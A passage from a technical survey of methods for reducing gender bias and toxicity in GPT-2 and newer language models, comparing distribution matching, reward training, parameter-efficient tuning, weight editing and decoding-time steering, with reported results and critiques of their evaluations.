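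Discarding some of the output can close most of the remaining gap. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, started with the model trained to write about scientists. In their test, 27.3% of its biographies were about women. They compared each text's tilted score with the probability that the trained model gave it, and were more likely to keep texts that the model produced too rarely. Keeping one text in ten raised the share of women to 44.8%, with 99.7% of the texts about scientists. Keeping one in a thousand raised the share of women to 49.5%. Generating ten short texts for each one kept is practical with a model as small as GPT-2, but generating a thousand rarely is.

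### How much else changed

In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) repeated experiments of this kind and measured how much the trained models differed from the original. They also reported the type-token ratio, which falls as a text becomes more repetitive, and Self-BLEU, which rises as the texts become more alike.

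| Target for the biographies | Divergence from original | Type-token ratio, before and after | Self-BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half about women | 0.71 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| A quarter in each of four fields | 0.85 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| All about sports, half about women | 2.65 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.92 |

Neither measure of variety got much worse. Self-BLEU was already high, probably because most Wikipedia biographies open the same way, with name, birth date, nationality and occupation. The divergence of 0.71 is for a whole text of 40 tokens. Per token, the original model assigns the new model's writing only about 2% less probability on average than the new model does. The divergence for sports is higher largely because the target was for every biography to be about sports. If 17.5% of the original biographies are about sports, reaching that target requires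 a divergence of at least 1.74.

Some of the change probably had nothing to do with gender. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 36.7% by reweighting alone would take a divergence of only 0.35, about half of what Korbak and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different training runs. They also tried subtracting a baseline from the weights in each update, which makes training less noisy. This reduced the divergence from 0.71 to 0.66.

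These results are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence about fluency. A low divergence means that the original model would assign the new texts a high probability, but GPT-2 also assigns high probability to some bad sentences. One published sample describes a person as an "actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then uses "he". Another lists a woman's occupations as "lawyer, judge and judge". Without matching samples from the original model, we can't tell whether the training caused such errors. Ratings by people who did not know which model wrote each text would be much better evidence.

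### Why maximising a reward can produce repetitive text

Reinforcement learning is a more common way to give a language model a desired property. The researcher defines a reward, such as 1 for a biography about a woman and 0 for any other, and trains the model to maximize its average reward. A model that fully maximizes this reward writes only about women. The reward also doesn't depend on grammar or variety, so one biography of a woman repeated a thousand times earns as much as a thousand different ones. Training can therefore lead the model to repeat a few phrases that reliably earn the reward.

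Korbak and colleagues compared reward maximisation with distribution matching, their term for Khalifa and colleagues' approach, on six tasks in which every text should have a given property. They left out the gender tasks because a reward that scores each text separately does not directly set a target such as half the texts being about women. In the task below, each text had to contain a word from a list about science.

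| Method | Texts with a listed word | Divergence from original | Type-token ratio | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 6% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Reward only | 100% | 66.68 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Reward with penalty | 100% | 5.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Distribution matching | 52% | 2.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Trained only on the reward, the model met the requirement every time but wrote badly. In another task, which required the word "WikiLeaks", it produced texts that repeated "committee chair", one of which appeared 570 times among 10,000 samples. Distribution matching kept the writing much closer to the original model's, but nearly half of its texts in the science task contained none of the listed words.

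The usual remedy for collapse is to subtract a penalty for leaving the original model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,a)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Endless repetition is so improbable under the original model that the penalty outweighs the reward. Korbak and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is proportional to $a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is again a tilted version of the original.

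The two approaches are therefore more similar than they appear in the table. With a reward of 1 for biographies about women, a penalty of $\beta=1/\lambda$ has the same ideal solution as a target share. In the example with ten biographies, setting $\beta$ to 0.455 would make half of the output about the woman. In practice, distribution matching calculates $\lambda$ from the chosen share, whereas someone using a penalty normally sets $\beta$ without knowing what share will result.

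The penalty does not always prevent collapse. In the earlier experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, penalised training reduced variety in 5 of 17 tasks. When the goal was very positive text, 4,418 of 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. But both studies gave the penalised method a target divergence of 6, and in the 2022 comparison it ended within 0.12 of that value in all six tasks. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety but produced fewer texts with the desired property.

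### Newer models

The same idea works on models much larger than GPT-2. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) used the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B-IT to write children's stories about characters with a given profession. In its stories about lawyers, only 18% of the lawyers were female. Prompting the model to make characters male or female with equal probability helped, but a considerable imbalance remained.

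They then fine-tuned the model towards equal numbers of women and men in each profession, using two methods. The first estimates the tilt and uses it as a reward. It did slightly better than the method of Khalifa and colleagues at the same distance from the original model. The second directly minimises the squared error in the shares plus a multiple of the divergence. It left less than a third as much imbalance as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but moved further from the original model. Of six professions left out of the training, four became more balanced and two less, so the correction may not extend to every job.

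*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that standard preference training, which rewards preferred answers, pushes newer models towards a single best response instead of a mix. For 14 US occupations, the shares of women and men in the models' text were closer to those in the real workforce than to an even split. The formula works for either target, so the researcher must decide which is fair.

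*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) also lets the user choose the target distribution and uses the model's divergence from it as the training loss.

### What an equal share leaves untouched

Tilting multiplies the probability of every biography about a woman by the same factor, so their proportions relative to one another stay the same:

$$p(x\mid\text{woman})=a(x\mid\text{woman})$$

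Training toward a chosen share of women and men produces more biographies of women, but with the same stereotypes and the same regard for their subjects. If 60% of the women were actresses before training, 60% still are afterward. This is because the training changes the model as little as possible to reach the chosen share, so a perfectly trained copy would preserve the stereotypes exactly.

The overall mix of professions can shift as well. If 60% of the women's biographies and 20% of the men's are about artists, raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would also raise the share of artists from 24% to 40%, even though that was not a goal.

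A target for the whole collection can hide imbalances between professions, just as a pooled equitability ratio can. Separate targets for each profession, like those in the children's stories, would prevent this, but rare combinations of gender and profession are hard to estimate. Eikema and colleagues found that only 0.14% of the original biography model's texts were about female scientists. A sample of 20,000 texts would contain about 28 of them, too few to estimate $\lambda$ precisely or to represent the variety of biographies the model should learn to write.

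## Changing a few weights with few examples

Retraining on gender-swapped text and training towards a chosen share of women both adjust all of GPT-2's weights and need a lot of text. Someone who has found a few dozen prompts that bring out offensive text may want a smaller correction. Changing fewer weights, or restricting how they can change, reduces the computing resources needed for training. It should also reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow set of texts overwrites what a model learned earlier.

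### How much a smaller update saves

Xie and Lukasiewicz measured both benefits on GPT-2 small, using gender-swapped Wikipedia passages. They froze the original weights and trained only a small number of added values. In prompt tuning, these values form 16 vectors placed before the text as if they were words. Prefix tuning adds vectors to every layer, at the step where the model gathers information from earlier tokens. Adapter tuning inserts a small network into each layer. The scores are averages over five runs.

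| Method | Values trained | Stereotype score | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 0 | 62.65 | 29.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 12,288 | 61.30 | 30.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 294,912 | 61.35 | 31.4 |
| Adapter tuning | 304,320 | 60.33 | 35.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 124 million | 61.88 | 81.8 |

All three small updates lowered the stereotype score slightly more than full fine-tuning did, and perplexity rose by only 3% to 19%. Full fine-tuning on long blocks of OpenWebText did much less damage, so small updates seem to be less affected by unsuitable training text.

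The savings in computing were modest because each training step still runs the text through the whole model. Training took 5 hours instead of 7 and used 15 to 16 gigabytes of memory instead of 18. The savings in storage were larger, since the values from prompt tuning fit in about 50 kilobytes, compared with about 500 megabytes for a retrained copy of GPT-2 small. Deleting those values restores the original model.

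### Tuning under 1% of the weights

Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, used much less text, only 3,680 sentences. About a third came from WinoBias, a collection of sentences that describe professions with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The rest came from CrowS-Pairs. They trained the model on both sentences of each pair, including the stereotyped one.

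They froze GPT-2 small and then unfroze selected parts. The smallest was the layer-norm weights, which rescale the values passing through each layer. The next was the position embeddings, which represent where each token stands in the text. These are the results on StereoSet's gender items, averaged over ten runs:

| Weights trained | Share of model | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score | ICAT |
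|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.67 | 93.28 | 69.65 |
| Layer norm | 0.03% | 60.07 | 92.62 | 73.96 |
| Layer norm, positions | 0.66% | 60.34 | 92.61 | 73.45 |
| Layer norm, positions, word embeddings | 31.68% | 64.71 | 91.60 | 64.64 |
| All | 100% | 61.47 | 92.53 | 71.31 |

Training 0.03% of the weights lowered the stereotype score by 2.6 points, more than training all of them did. The change is small, but larger than the standard deviation between runs (1.29). Also training the word embeddings made the model more stereotyped than the original. Gira and colleagues suggest that the prejudice StereoSet measures is located in a small part of GPT-2, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because rescaling the values in every layer also changes the effect of all the frozen weights.

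Updating only the layer-norm weights took longer than updating the full model, about 55 seconds compared with about 26 on one graphics card. Each pass through the data was faster (9.1 seconds compared with 13.2), but the layer-norm version needed six passes and the full model only two. Both times are so short that speed is no reason to choose either method at this scale.

Gira and colleagues describe their method as resilient to catastrophic forgetting, but their evidence is the language-modelling score, which may not reflect a large rise in held-out perplexity. Their published samples are less reassuring. One tuned model called Bangladesh "a pretty strong economy", then began a sentence about "the Muslim person". Another continued a prompt about Bibles by mentioning a white woman in a black veil. The models have probably picked up the subject matter and style of the CrowS-Pairs sentences.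 Three samples per prompt are too few to show how often this happens, but a debiased model that brings up race and religion unprompted would be a poor result.

### Learning a gender direction from gradients

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) instead changes nearly all the weights, but only along a learned direction that two numbers control.

The method relies on gradients. For a given text and next token, the gradient has one number per weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's loss on that token. For the opening "Alice explained the vision as best", the program computes one gradient for "she", which fits the name, and another for "he". It then subtracts the second from the first, which cancels what they have in common, such as changes that would make any pronoun more likely, and leaves the part related to gender.

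A small network then learns to predict this difference from the first gradient, $g$, after compressing it to a single number $h$ between −1 and 1:

$$h=\tanh(w_e\cdot g+b_e),\qquad d(h)=h\,w_d+b_d$$

Here $w_e$, $w_d$ and $b_d$ each have one entry per weight of the language model, apart from its prediction layer, which the method leaves out. On test sentences, $h$ separated female from male pronouns almost perfectly for GPT-2. To change the model, the researchers choose $h$ and a step size $\alpha$, and add the result to the weights $W$:

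$$W'=W+\alpha\,d(h)$$

This method takes considerable compute. The network has three times as many parameters as the weights it modifies, and it trained for 23,653 steps. Others don't have to repeat the training, however, because Drechsel and Herbold published the debiased GPT-2 for download.

They chose $h$ and $\alpha$ from 240 combinations. For each one, they gave the model openings such as "The person, who loves taking care of babies, has the first name" and added up the probabilities of female names, $P_F$, and of male names, $P_M$. The winning combination had the highest value of

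$$\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{PPL}}\times\text{average of }\big(1-|P_F-P_M|\big)\big(P_F+P_M\big)$$

where PPL is the perplexity on book text without gendered words. They also selected versions meant to favour women or men.

| GPT-2 | Female names | Male names | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8% | 8.9% | 62.63 | 91.02 |
| Debiased | 17.2% | 13.0% | 59.09 | 90.44 |
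| Meant to favour women | 27.0% | 6.1% | 59.36 | 90.82 |
| Meant to favour men | 12.3% | 13.0% | 65.06 | 91.11 |

The debiased model's stereotype score was 3.5 points lower than the original's. The 95% confidence intervals, about ±2 points each, overlap, although comparing the two models item by item might give a clearer answer. More seriously, another version that strongly favoured female names had almost the same stereotype score as the debiased one, and the version with the most even split between female and male names had the worst score. A lower stereotype score is therefore weak evidence that the model treats women and men more equally.

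The selection formula's value also increases with the combined probability of all names, not just with balance. For GPT-2, the value rose from 0.012 to 0.031, mainly because that probability rose from 11.7% to 30.2%. Perfect balance alone could not have raised the original model's value above 0.013.

Language modelling became only slightly worse, with perplexity on the book text rising from about 8.3 to 8.4. But Drechsel and Herbold show only the most likely next tokens after prompts such as "The woman worked as a", so the method's effect on longer generated text is unknown. It is also unclear whether the change lasts through further training. After the debiased GPT-2 learned a pronoun-resolution task, its stereotype score was still low, at 57.9, but a bias measure based on its internal representations had risen from 0.15 to 0.37.

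### Repairing one token at a time

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, treat a toxic continuation like a software bug, to be located, fixed and tested. Their program handles each prompt as follows:

1. The model continues the prompt by greedy choice, and a toxicity classifier scores the text after each token. The program notes the first token at which the score exceeds 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
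2. It removes each of the last five tokens in turn. The token whose removal lowers the score most marks the place to repair.
3. It tries the 30 most probable tokens at that place and sorts them into those that leave the text toxic and those that do not. The most probable acceptable token becomes the preferred one.
4. It edits the weights to favour the preferred token over the toxic ones.
5. It generates the whole text again. If toxicity has risen by more than 0.02, it restores the old weights. Otherwise it keeps the edit and looks for the next toxic place, with a limit of 15 repairs per prompt.

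The program does not need a list of offensive words. Hsu and colleagues offer two ways of editing for step 4, constrained optimisation and null-space projection.

Constrained optimisation edits the output matrix, which turns the model's internal state $\mathbf{h}$ into logits. The logit of token $v$ is $w_v\cdot\mathbf{h}$, where $w_v$ is that token's row of the matrix. For a preferred token $s$ and a toxic token $t$, the edited rows must satisfy

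$$(w'_s-w'_t)\cdot\mathbf{h}\ge 0.1$$

Suppose the toxic token has a logit of 5.0 and the preferred one 4.2. The edit has to raise the difference by 0.9, from −0.8 to the required 0.1. If this is the only constraint and $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}=10$, the smallest change adds $0.045\,\mathbf{h}$ to $w_s$ and subtracts the same amount from $w_t$. The preferred token's logit becomes 4.65 and the toxic token's becomes 4.55.

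Greedy decoding will now pick the preferred token. But if these were the only two tokens, sampling would still produce the toxic one 47.5% of the time, down from 69%.

The solver must meet several hundred constraints. Some protect places the program has already repaired, and others require the model to keep its top choices in continuations of 50 neutral prompts. The solver searches for the smallest edit that satisfies them all, using only combinations of four patterns across the vocabulary. For GPT-2 small, this restriction reduces the unknowns from 38.6 million to 3,072, although the edit can still change every row of the matrix.

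Null-space projection edits weights in the middle and later layers. The program records the inputs $k$ that a layer receives on neutral text and builds a matrix $P$ that maps them to nearly zero. It then applies every edit $\Delta$ through this matrix:

$$(W+\Delta P)\,k=Wk+\Delta Pk\approx Wk$$

Neutral inputs therefore produce almost the same output as before. For example, if neutral inputs varied only in their first coordinate, the edit could respond only to the other coordinates. This works better when the neutral text represents what people will later use the model for.

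Step 5's guarantee applies to either kind of edit, but it covers only greedy continuations of the repaired prompts. Each accepted edit may also add up to 0.02 to the toxicity score, so 15 edits could in principle add 0.3.

### FORGE's results on GPT-2

Hsu and colleagues took 42 repair prompts and 1,886 different test prompts from the gender and sex part of HolisticBias, a collection of prompts that describe people in many ways. They measured bias by adding up how far each group's average toxicity $T_g$ was from the average $\bar T$ over all groups:

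$$B=\sum_g\left|\bar T-T_g\right|$$

The researchers chose at most six repair prompts per group, so there must be at least seven groups. The score therefore measures more than the gap between women and men.

Hsu and colleagues compared FORGE with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same prompts. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. They applied it to the output matrix with a rank of 8, which for GPT-2 small means training about 408,000 values. Full fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. Both methods lowered the probability of the toxic continuations while also training on neutral text. They also compared FORGE with Attention Pruning, which removes some of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens.

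| Method on GPT-2 | Fall in measured bias | Fall in average toxicity | Rise in held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, projection | 94.1% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, optimisation | 72.3% | 70.9% | 7.4% |
| LoRA | 76.8% | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Attention Pruning | 73.9% | 66.0% | 19.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.3% | 79.9% | 407.2% |

Projection reduced bias the most and raised perplexity the least. Optimisation reduced bias slightly less than LoRA did, but raised perplexity less than a third as much.

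Full fine-tuning damaged the model severely, raising perplexity from 46 to 231. A few dozen prompts are too few to constrain 124 million weights, and penalising toxic tokens gives the model no training signal for what to write instead. Full fine-tuning on a large collection of gender-swapped text raised GPT-2 small's perplexity by only 13.5%, so the damage comes from this training setup rather than from updating all the weights.

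The 407% figure also exaggerates the cost of full fine-tuning, because training continued for as long as the measured bias kept improving. Hsu and colleagues ran it again with a rule that stopped training once perplexity passed a set multiple of its original value:

| Perplexity limit | Fall in measured bias | Rise in perplexity | Training passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 82.6% | 22.9% | 1 |
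| 1.5 times | 79.0% | 51.8% | 2 |
| 2 times | 89.3% | 136.3% | 4 |
| 3 times | 88.2% | 224.7% | 6 |

With the strictest limit, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on both measures. It also reduced bias more than FORGE's optimisation, but raised perplexity three times as much. Projection still did clearly better than every setting. The reruns varied only the stopping rule, so a lower learning rate or more weight on the neutral text might still improve the fine-tuned models.

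FORGE also gave steadier results than LoRA when the researchers reduced the number of repair prompts from 42 to 1. LoRA's measured bias fluctuated with the number of prompts, while both versions of FORGE settled at a low value once they had enough prompts. This is partly because only 9 of the 42 prompts needed a repair in the optimisation run, and adding a prompt that triggers no edit cannot change the model.

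Those 9 prompts led to 16 accepted edits and one rejected edit. The 16 edits reduced average toxicity by 71% on 1,886 prompts that the program had never repaired. The method therefore affects the model's output much more broadly than its procedure suggests. That is useful if the aim is to reduce toxicity in general, but the edits may also have changed many harmless continuations.

### How much of the fall in bias is a fall in toxicity

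FORGE's bias score $B$, like other gaps in toxicity, can shrink simply because toxicity falls for every group. Dividing $B$ by average toxicity removes this effect. The result is 0.4618 / 0.1390, or about 3.3, for the original GPT-2. It is 0.0274 / 0.0119, or 2.3, after projection and 0.1278 / 0.0404, or 3.2, after optimisation.

Relative to overall toxicity, the differences between groups therefore shrank by about 31% with projection and 5% with optimisation, far less than the published reductions of 94.1% and 72.3%. For optimisation, lower toxicity alone would have reduced the bias score to 0.134, close to the measured 0.128, so almost all of the improvement came from GPT-2 becoming less toxic towards everyone. LoRA's ratio of bias to average toxicity was 2.4, about as good as projection's.

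Hsu and colleagues also tested two sizes each of the newer model families Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Measured bias fell by 70% to 99.5%, and perplexity rose by at most 20.4%. The ratios vary much more:

| Model | Original | After projection | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.4 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
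| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Projection lowered the ratio for all five models, so it seems to make the groups more equal as well as reducing toxicity. Optimisation raised the ratio for three of them, including Qwen2.5-3B, where it had cut the published bias score by 87.9%. In those three models, toxicity fell overall, but the remaining toxicity was distributed less evenly among the groups.

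The Llama results with projection are the strongest evidence that an edit can reduce relative differences, but they need checking. In Llama-3.2-1B, the groups' deviations from the average added up to only 0.0019. A model that gave every group nearly the same bland continuation would also produce this result, and perplexity did rise by 20%. Measuring the similarity between different groups' continuations would help rule this out.

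The ratio is also a rough check, because it depends on the published average toxicity giving every group equal weight, as the bias formula does, and because small classifier errors can change it a lot when toxicity is close to zero. The same kind of toxicity score also guided the repairs and measured their success, so an edit that exploited the classifier's mistakes would count as an improvement.

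The perplexity figures come from Wikipedia articles, not from continuations of the test prompts. An edit could barely change GPT-2's predictions on those articles and still make its sentences about women or transgender people repetitive, evasive or irrelevant. Projection makes such damage easier to miss because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour on neutral text. Hsu and colleagues report no human ratings of the repaired model's continuations, so the 3.1% rise in perplexity does not show how fluent or relevant its text about these groups is.

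## Steering the model while it generates

Fine-tuning and weight editing change GPT-2 before anyone uses it. A researcher can instead keep the original weights and correct the model's predictions as it generates text. The correction can be applied to the prompt, the model's internal state or the probabilities used to choose each token. Users can switch it off at any time, and most of these methods let them adjust its strength without more training. However, the correction usually requires extra computation for every token.

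Yang and colleagues timed several of these methods with GPT-2 small on one graphics processor. Without debiasing, the model took 1.34 seconds to generate 100 tokens and used 1.93 gigabytes of memory. These two figures are the baseline for their timings below.

### Trigger phrases

The simplest way to intervene is to change the prompt. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) looked for a phrase to put before a prompt that would make GPT-2 small write more favourably about both women and men. They adapted a search that other researchers had used to find phrases that made GPT-2 produce racist text.

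The search needs openings, such as "The woman was described as", and endings that people have labelled for regard. Sheng and colleagues took 302 endings from their 2019 study, of which 117 were negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive. For a candidate phrase $t$, the program adds up the log-probabilities that GPT-2 gives to the endings:

$$S_{d,r}(t)=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid t,x,y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is an opening about group $d$, and $y$ is an ending with regard $r$. The search then looks for the phrase that maximises

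$$\alpha\sum_{d}\left(S_{d,\text{neutral}}+S_{d,\text{positive}}\right)-\beta\sum_{d}S_{d,\text{negative}}$$

where $d$ runs over women and men. The program starts with "the the the the the the" and works through the tokens from left to right, replacing each one with a token that improves the total. It stops when no replacement helps. This took one to two hours on one graphics card.

The phrase found for women and men was "NAS WATCHEDBuyableInstoreAndOnline KDE kindsonian". It means nothing to readers, but the program can hide it and show only the rest of the text.

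The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the search rewards favourable endings and penalises negative ones, and setting both to 1 worked best. After the search, the strength of the phrase's effect can't be adjusted gradually, because the phrase is either in the prompt or not, and changing a single token can have an unpredictable effect.

The objective pushes text about women and text about men in the same direction and doesn't include the gap between them, so the gap shrinks only if the group with more negative text improves more. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and present lower negativity as a way to narrow the gap.

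The researchers generated 1,000 texts per group with and without the phrase. A classifier measured a smaller gap in negative regard between the groups when the phrase was present. They tested only openings about respect, such as "The man was known for", so the result doesn't show how the phrase affects texts with occupation openings, such as "The woman worked as a".

Human annotators also rated the grammar of 50 texts per group. The average rose from 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5 for texts about men and from 4.9 to 5.0 for texts about women, so the phrase did not damage grammar. But annotators were told that a text "doesn't have to make sense to be grammatical", so the ratings don't measure relevance, which trigger phrases are most likely to harm.

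The main risk is that the generated text picks up the phrase's subject matter. A phrase the search found for race contained "Leica" and "natureconservancy", and words about photography and nature then became common in the texts about both groups. Stereotypes can also remain. One published sample generated with the gender phrase reads "The woman was known for her work on the kitchen".

Sheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with DialoGPT, a chat model based on GPT-2, using questions such as "What was Molly known for?" Average regard, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.31 for female names and 0.35 for male names. With a new trigger phrase, the average rose to 0.57 for both.

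The rise in regard is large, but the evidence that the gap closed is weak. Sheng and colleagues call the original gap of 0.04 highly significant, with a z-score of 12.2. But when they randomly divided the names into two groups 100 times, the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. A gap of 0.04 is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations from zero, and about one in five random divisions would produce a gap at least that large. The reported z-score is about ten times too high, probably because the calculation divided the standard deviation by the square root of 100.

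Yang and colleagues measured 2.68 seconds per 100 tokens with the phrase added, twice the time for GPT-2 alone. They attribute this to the longer input, though a phrase of a few tokens should add little time. A program that stores its calculations for the phrase and reuses them should be faster. The researchers also found that the phrases did not work well with other prompts, so a new application may need a new search.

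### Self-debiasing

A language model that has learned stereotypes can help identify them. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) runs the model on two prompts at each step: the ordinary prompt $x$, and a version $x'$ that starts with a description of the unwanted text, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". The method treats any token that is more likely after $x'$ than after $x$ as suspect, and lowers its probability in the continuation of $x$.

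For each token $w$, the program computes the difference

$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid x')$$

and then the new probability

$$\tilde p(w\mid x)\propto p(w\mid x)\cdot\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Delta(w)\ge 0\\ \max\left(0.01,\,e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}\right) & \text{if }\Delta(w)<0\end{cases}$$

The sign $\propto$ means the program rescales the results so that they add up to one. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the steering. The floor of 0.01 prevents any token's probability from falling to zero, which would make perplexity infinite if that token appeared in a test text.

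Suppose GPT-2 could continue "The woman worked as a" with only three words, and the description of sexist text made "nurse" more likely. With $\lambda=10$, the calculation would be:

| Next token | Ordinary prompt | After the description | Difference | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| doctor | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 |
| writer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.44 |

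The probabilities of "doctor" and "writer" rise only because the probability of "nurse" falls, so their ratio stays at two to three. If "The man worked as a" started with 0.10 for "nurse", 0.60 for "doctor" and 0.30 for "writer", and the description raised "doctor" to 0.70, the same procedure would give 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. The difference between the genders would fall from 40 percentage points to 11 for "nurse" and 6 for "doctor". "Writer", which has no gender association in this example, would become the most likely job for both.

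Because $\Delta$ is a difference between probabilities rather than a ratio, the method acts mainly on tokens that are already likely. If the description raised a rare insult's probability tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the factor would be 0.91 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.41 at $\lambda=100$. GPT-2 spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, which helps explain why researchers use high values of $\lambda$. For gender, Yang and colleagues used $\lambda=60$, which would reduce the probability of "nurse" to 1% in the three-word example.

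Schick and colleagues give two reasons not to simply ask the model for text that is not sexist. Language models of that time often handled negation badly, and a text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with race, since nobody would describe a text on an unrelated topic that way. A direct instruction would therefore change the probabilities of all words, while self-debiasing lowers only those that the description makes more likely.

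#### Results on GPT-2 XL

The original experiments with GPT-2 concerned toxicity rather than gender. Schick and colleagues used 1,225 prompts known to bring out toxic text and tried to suppress six attributes at once, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. They scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API. At $\lambda=100$, the average share of continuations with each attribute fell from 39.4% to 17.6%, and held-out perplexity on WikiText-2 rose 22%, from 17.5 to 21.4. Smaller values of $\lambda$ changed both figures less.

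Crowd workers then judged continuations of 100 of these prompts, again at $\lambda=100$:

| | GPT-2 XL | With self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged fluent | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Judged coherent with the prompt | 86.3% | 91.0% |
| Unwanted attributes, average | 25.2% | 12.7% |

The gains in fluency and coherence are small enough to be due to chance, but the human ratings show no sign of a loss, even though perplexity gets worse. Schick and colleagues observe that the procedure lowers the probability of some harmless words, which may partly explain the difference. A Wikipedia article that contains such a word becomes less probable, but a continuation can use another word and read just as well.

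The gender tests of self-debiasing covered only three BERT and RoBERTa models, which fill in missing words. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of paired sentences where 50 counts as unbiased, the models had gender scores of 58.0, 55.3 and 58.4. Self-debiasing brought these closer to 50, at 51.9, 54.2 and 54.2, but the results don't show how it would change GPT-2's sentences about women.

Self-debiasing may also work less well with the smallest GPT-2 than with the largest. In a separate experiment, Schick and colleagues showed each model a text and asked whether it had one of six attributes, such as containing a threat. GPT-2 XL answered correctly 72.7% of the time on average, while GPT-2 small did no better than chance on any attribute. Self-debiasing doesn't require the model to answer such questions, but it relies on the model responding sensibly to the description.

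The model has to process a second prompt, but a graphics processor can handle both at once. Yang and colleagues measured 1.35 seconds per 100 tokens, almost the same as for GPT-2 alone, and 2.18 gigabytes of memory. Each additional kind of bias needs its own description, which adds another prompt to process.

### Paired small models

Self-debiasing relies on what the model already associates with a description. Tong and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 small on stereotyped sentences and another on anti-stereotyped ones, then use the difference between the copies to correct a main model such as GPT-2 medium.

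At each step, all three models read the same text and produce logits. If $z$ holds the main model's logits, $z^{+}$ those of the anti-stereotype model and $z^{-}$ those of the stereotype model, the new probabilities are

$$\tilde p=\mathrm{softmax}\left(z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})\right)$$

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule can be written for each token as

$$\tilde p(w)\propto p(w)\left(\frac{p^{+}(w)}{p^{-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

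Continuing the example with $\alpha=1$, suppose the small models give these probabilities after "The woman worked as a":

| Next token | Main model | Anti-stereotype model | Stereotype model | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| doctor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| writer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.33 |

Unlike self-debiasing, this method can favour particular words. The original ratio of "doctor" to "writer" changes because the small models' probabilities differ more for "doctor". Raising $\alpha$ to 2 would square the ratios and give "doctor" 55%, leaving the distribution lopsided in a different way. Tong and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ in their main experiments.

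Both small models have weaker grammar and knowledge than GPT-2 medium, but subtracting one's logits from the other's cancels much of what they have in common. If they give a token the same logit, GPT-2 medium's logit for it doesn't change. The subtraction works only if all three models use the same vocabulary, so that token number 5,000, say, is the same word in each. The versions of GPT-2 share a vocabulary, so a small one can correct a large one.

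Tong and colleagues took their training data from RedditBias, a collection of biased sentences from Reddit. They used 505 stereotyped sentences about gender and 505 anti-stereotyped ones made by swapping the group or the trait. Fine-tuning took about five minutes, compared with about 20 for tuning GPT-2 medium directly.

Some of the examples meant to show fair writing do so poorly. One sentence from the stereotyped set calls "the cleaning lady" a "smoking hot babe", and one from the fair set says that "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice". The job has changed, but both sentences comment on the woman's looks. The difference between the two models will therefore discourage "cleaning" more reliably than it discourages remarks about appearance.

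When a stereotype has no clear opposite, an untuned copy of GPT-2 small can replace the anti-stereotype model. The correction then only steers the text away from stereotypes, without examples of what to write instead.

Training the two small models takes little computation, but running them adds more during generation. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and the small models add 248 million, so each token takes roughly 70% more computation than with the main model alone, although the small models can run in parallel if there is enough memory. The relative increase shrinks as the main model grows.

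### When the word belongs in the sentence

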